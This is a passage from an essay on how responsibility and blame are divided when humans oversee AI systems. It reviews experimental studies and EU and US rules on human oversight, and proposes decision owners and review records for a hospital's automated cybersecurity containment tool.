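*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring moral responsibility, using simulated crashes. Its 274 participants each oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered each participant six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and everyone could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants offered one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six.

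A request to isolate a server that the analyst can only accept or refuse resembles the study's single-action version. Offering her a second workable response, such as disabling the suspicious account, might preserve her sense of responsibility. But participants made better decisions only when the AI left them one action, and that AI always kept the right action available until the final emergency. Faas and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-choices", options that designers add for show. Such options may make an analyst feel responsible, but they don't help her catch errors.

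### How observers divide the blame

Outside observers tend to underestimate how much automation limits the operator. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 60 students worked in pairs, one using an alert system while the other watched. Users and observers judged the abilities of the person and the system similarly. However, observers gave too little weight to the system's capability when judging the user's responsibility, while users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to a factory control room and found a comparable error among managers, who considered operators more responsible for failures than the model justified. The study covered only one type of failure.

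The clearest support for Elish comes from driving. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story about a car that suddenly told its driver to take over and then crashed. Readers recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but did not hold that driver less responsible. On a 100-point scale, they rated the vehicle's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below. They assigned about as much blame to drivers whose minds had wandered as to drivers who had chosen to look for a podcast.

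Observers seem to assign similar responsibility whether the human is in or on the loop. In the first experiment of *In the loop, out of sync*, 260 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. Their responsibility ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital's board each stayed very similar whether the nurse had to authorise the decision or could only intervene. All three ratings changed markedly when the nurse was out of the loop, and the nurse's changed most. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people held a supervisor more responsible for a supervised AI system than for a fully autonomous one.

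The second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. Poor design increased the blame on the IT staff and the board but did not reduce the nurse's. The effects were fairly small, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in the ratings. A badly designed tool may therefore not excuse a hospital's analyst in the public's eyes.

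Other studies appear to contradict this pattern. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for crashes, but each story had only one driver, so nobody had to divide blame between a person and a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI system than to one who works with another human, perhaps because they see the human as the only team member with legitimate moral discretion.

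Meier, Wylie and Laham offer a different explanation in *Who's to Blame*. In three studies with 628 participants, blame depended on who had broken a norm, regardless of whether that was a person or a machine. Blaming one also reduced the blame for the other. These findings could fit the driving results if readers thought the driver had broken a norm by failing to take over. If so, a policy requiring the analyst to review every isolation creates a norm that people will later accuse her of breaking, even if she has no time to follow it.

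These participants all judged short stories or laboratory tasks, whereas a coroner or hospital board would hear far more evidence. Judgments about blame also differ from judgments about who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

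### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, with stricter rules at the higher levels, as Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

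- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list does not include approval before every action, so a human-on-the-loop system can comply. The Act does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

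The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances, police and firefighters, so the Copenhagen model for detecting cardiac arrests during calls would probably qualify. It also includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts interpret the Act, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components.

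The hospital's containment tool is therefore probably not high-risk, although it can cut the wards off from their documents. A tool that defends a water plant's network and also adjusts its pumps would be harder to classify, because it does more than cybersecurity.

As of December 2026, these duties are not yet in force even for high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

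The EU's NIS2 directive is more relevant to the hospital's tool. It sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, including many healthcare providers, and member states apply it through national laws. Management bodies must approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must make it possible to hold these bodies liable if the organisation breaches its duty to manage cybersecurity risks, though other national rules can limit the liability of public institutions and officials.

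NIS2 does not specify whether a person has to approve containment. But the measures it requires include incident handling and business continuity, so the board of a covered hospital would have trouble arguing that its tool's authority to disconnect servers was a purely technical matter. Covered organisations must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. NIS2's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of data or services, so a serious wrongful isolation could arguably count as one.

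Some American rules that are not specific to AI assign duties to particular people. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals to name an official responsible for their security policies, and to respond to and document security incidents. The market-access rule that Knight Capital broke requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's automatic controls comply.

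### What to settle beforehand

A security vendor's executive argues in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that named leaders remain responsible for an AI tool's decisions, in most cases the chief information security officer. That is sensible for attacks the tool misses, but it works less well for wrongful containment, because that officer may not know what the wards can manage without. The hospital could instead make one person responsible for decisions about each type of action.

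| Class of action | Decision owner | Whom the owner must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating office laptops | Head of the SOC | IT support |
| Isolating the file server | Director responsible for the wards | Head of security |
| Stopping ventilation equipment | Head of facilities | Head of security and clinical staff |

The owner decides in advance whether the tool may act alone and is responsible for that decision. If two people share the role, each may assume that the other has read the test results, so the hospital should name only one owner.

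The owner then needs to put the decision in writing. For the file server, the document might authorise one version of the tool to isolate that server if nobody answers a request within ten minutes. It should state the error rate that the owner accepted, the evidence for it, who may suspend the tool, and when the authority expires. The authority should end early if the underlying model is replaced. The document should also protect an analyst who follows it from personal blame if the isolation is wrong. Without that protection, the owner could take credit for fast containment while night-shift analysts take the blame for mistakes.

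Finally, the hospital needs a record of what the reviewer saw. A log that reads "03:12, approved by analyst" is close to a moral crumple zone in itself, since it preserves her name and nothing about the tool's mistake. A useful record keeps:

- the recommendation, its stated effects and the evidence as they appeared on her screen,
- the version of the tool,
- when the request arrived, when she opened it and when she decided,
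- how many other requests were waiting, and
- what would have happened if she had done nothing.

For automatic actions, the record should show whether the notice reached the operator's screen before the veto window closed. Otherwise, investigators could mistake the operator's silence for consent. The software has to save the original display, because a summary regenerated a month later may differ from the one the operator read.

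Managers can also use such detailed records for surveillance. If they punish analysts for not opening every link, analysts will learn to open every link without reading it. A better use is to show the record to several colleagues who don't know how the case ended, give them the same number of minutes, and ask what they would do. If four out of five also approve the isolation, disciplining the night-shift analyst who approved it will not prevent the next mistake, and the hospital should look for the fault in the tool, the display or the time allowed.
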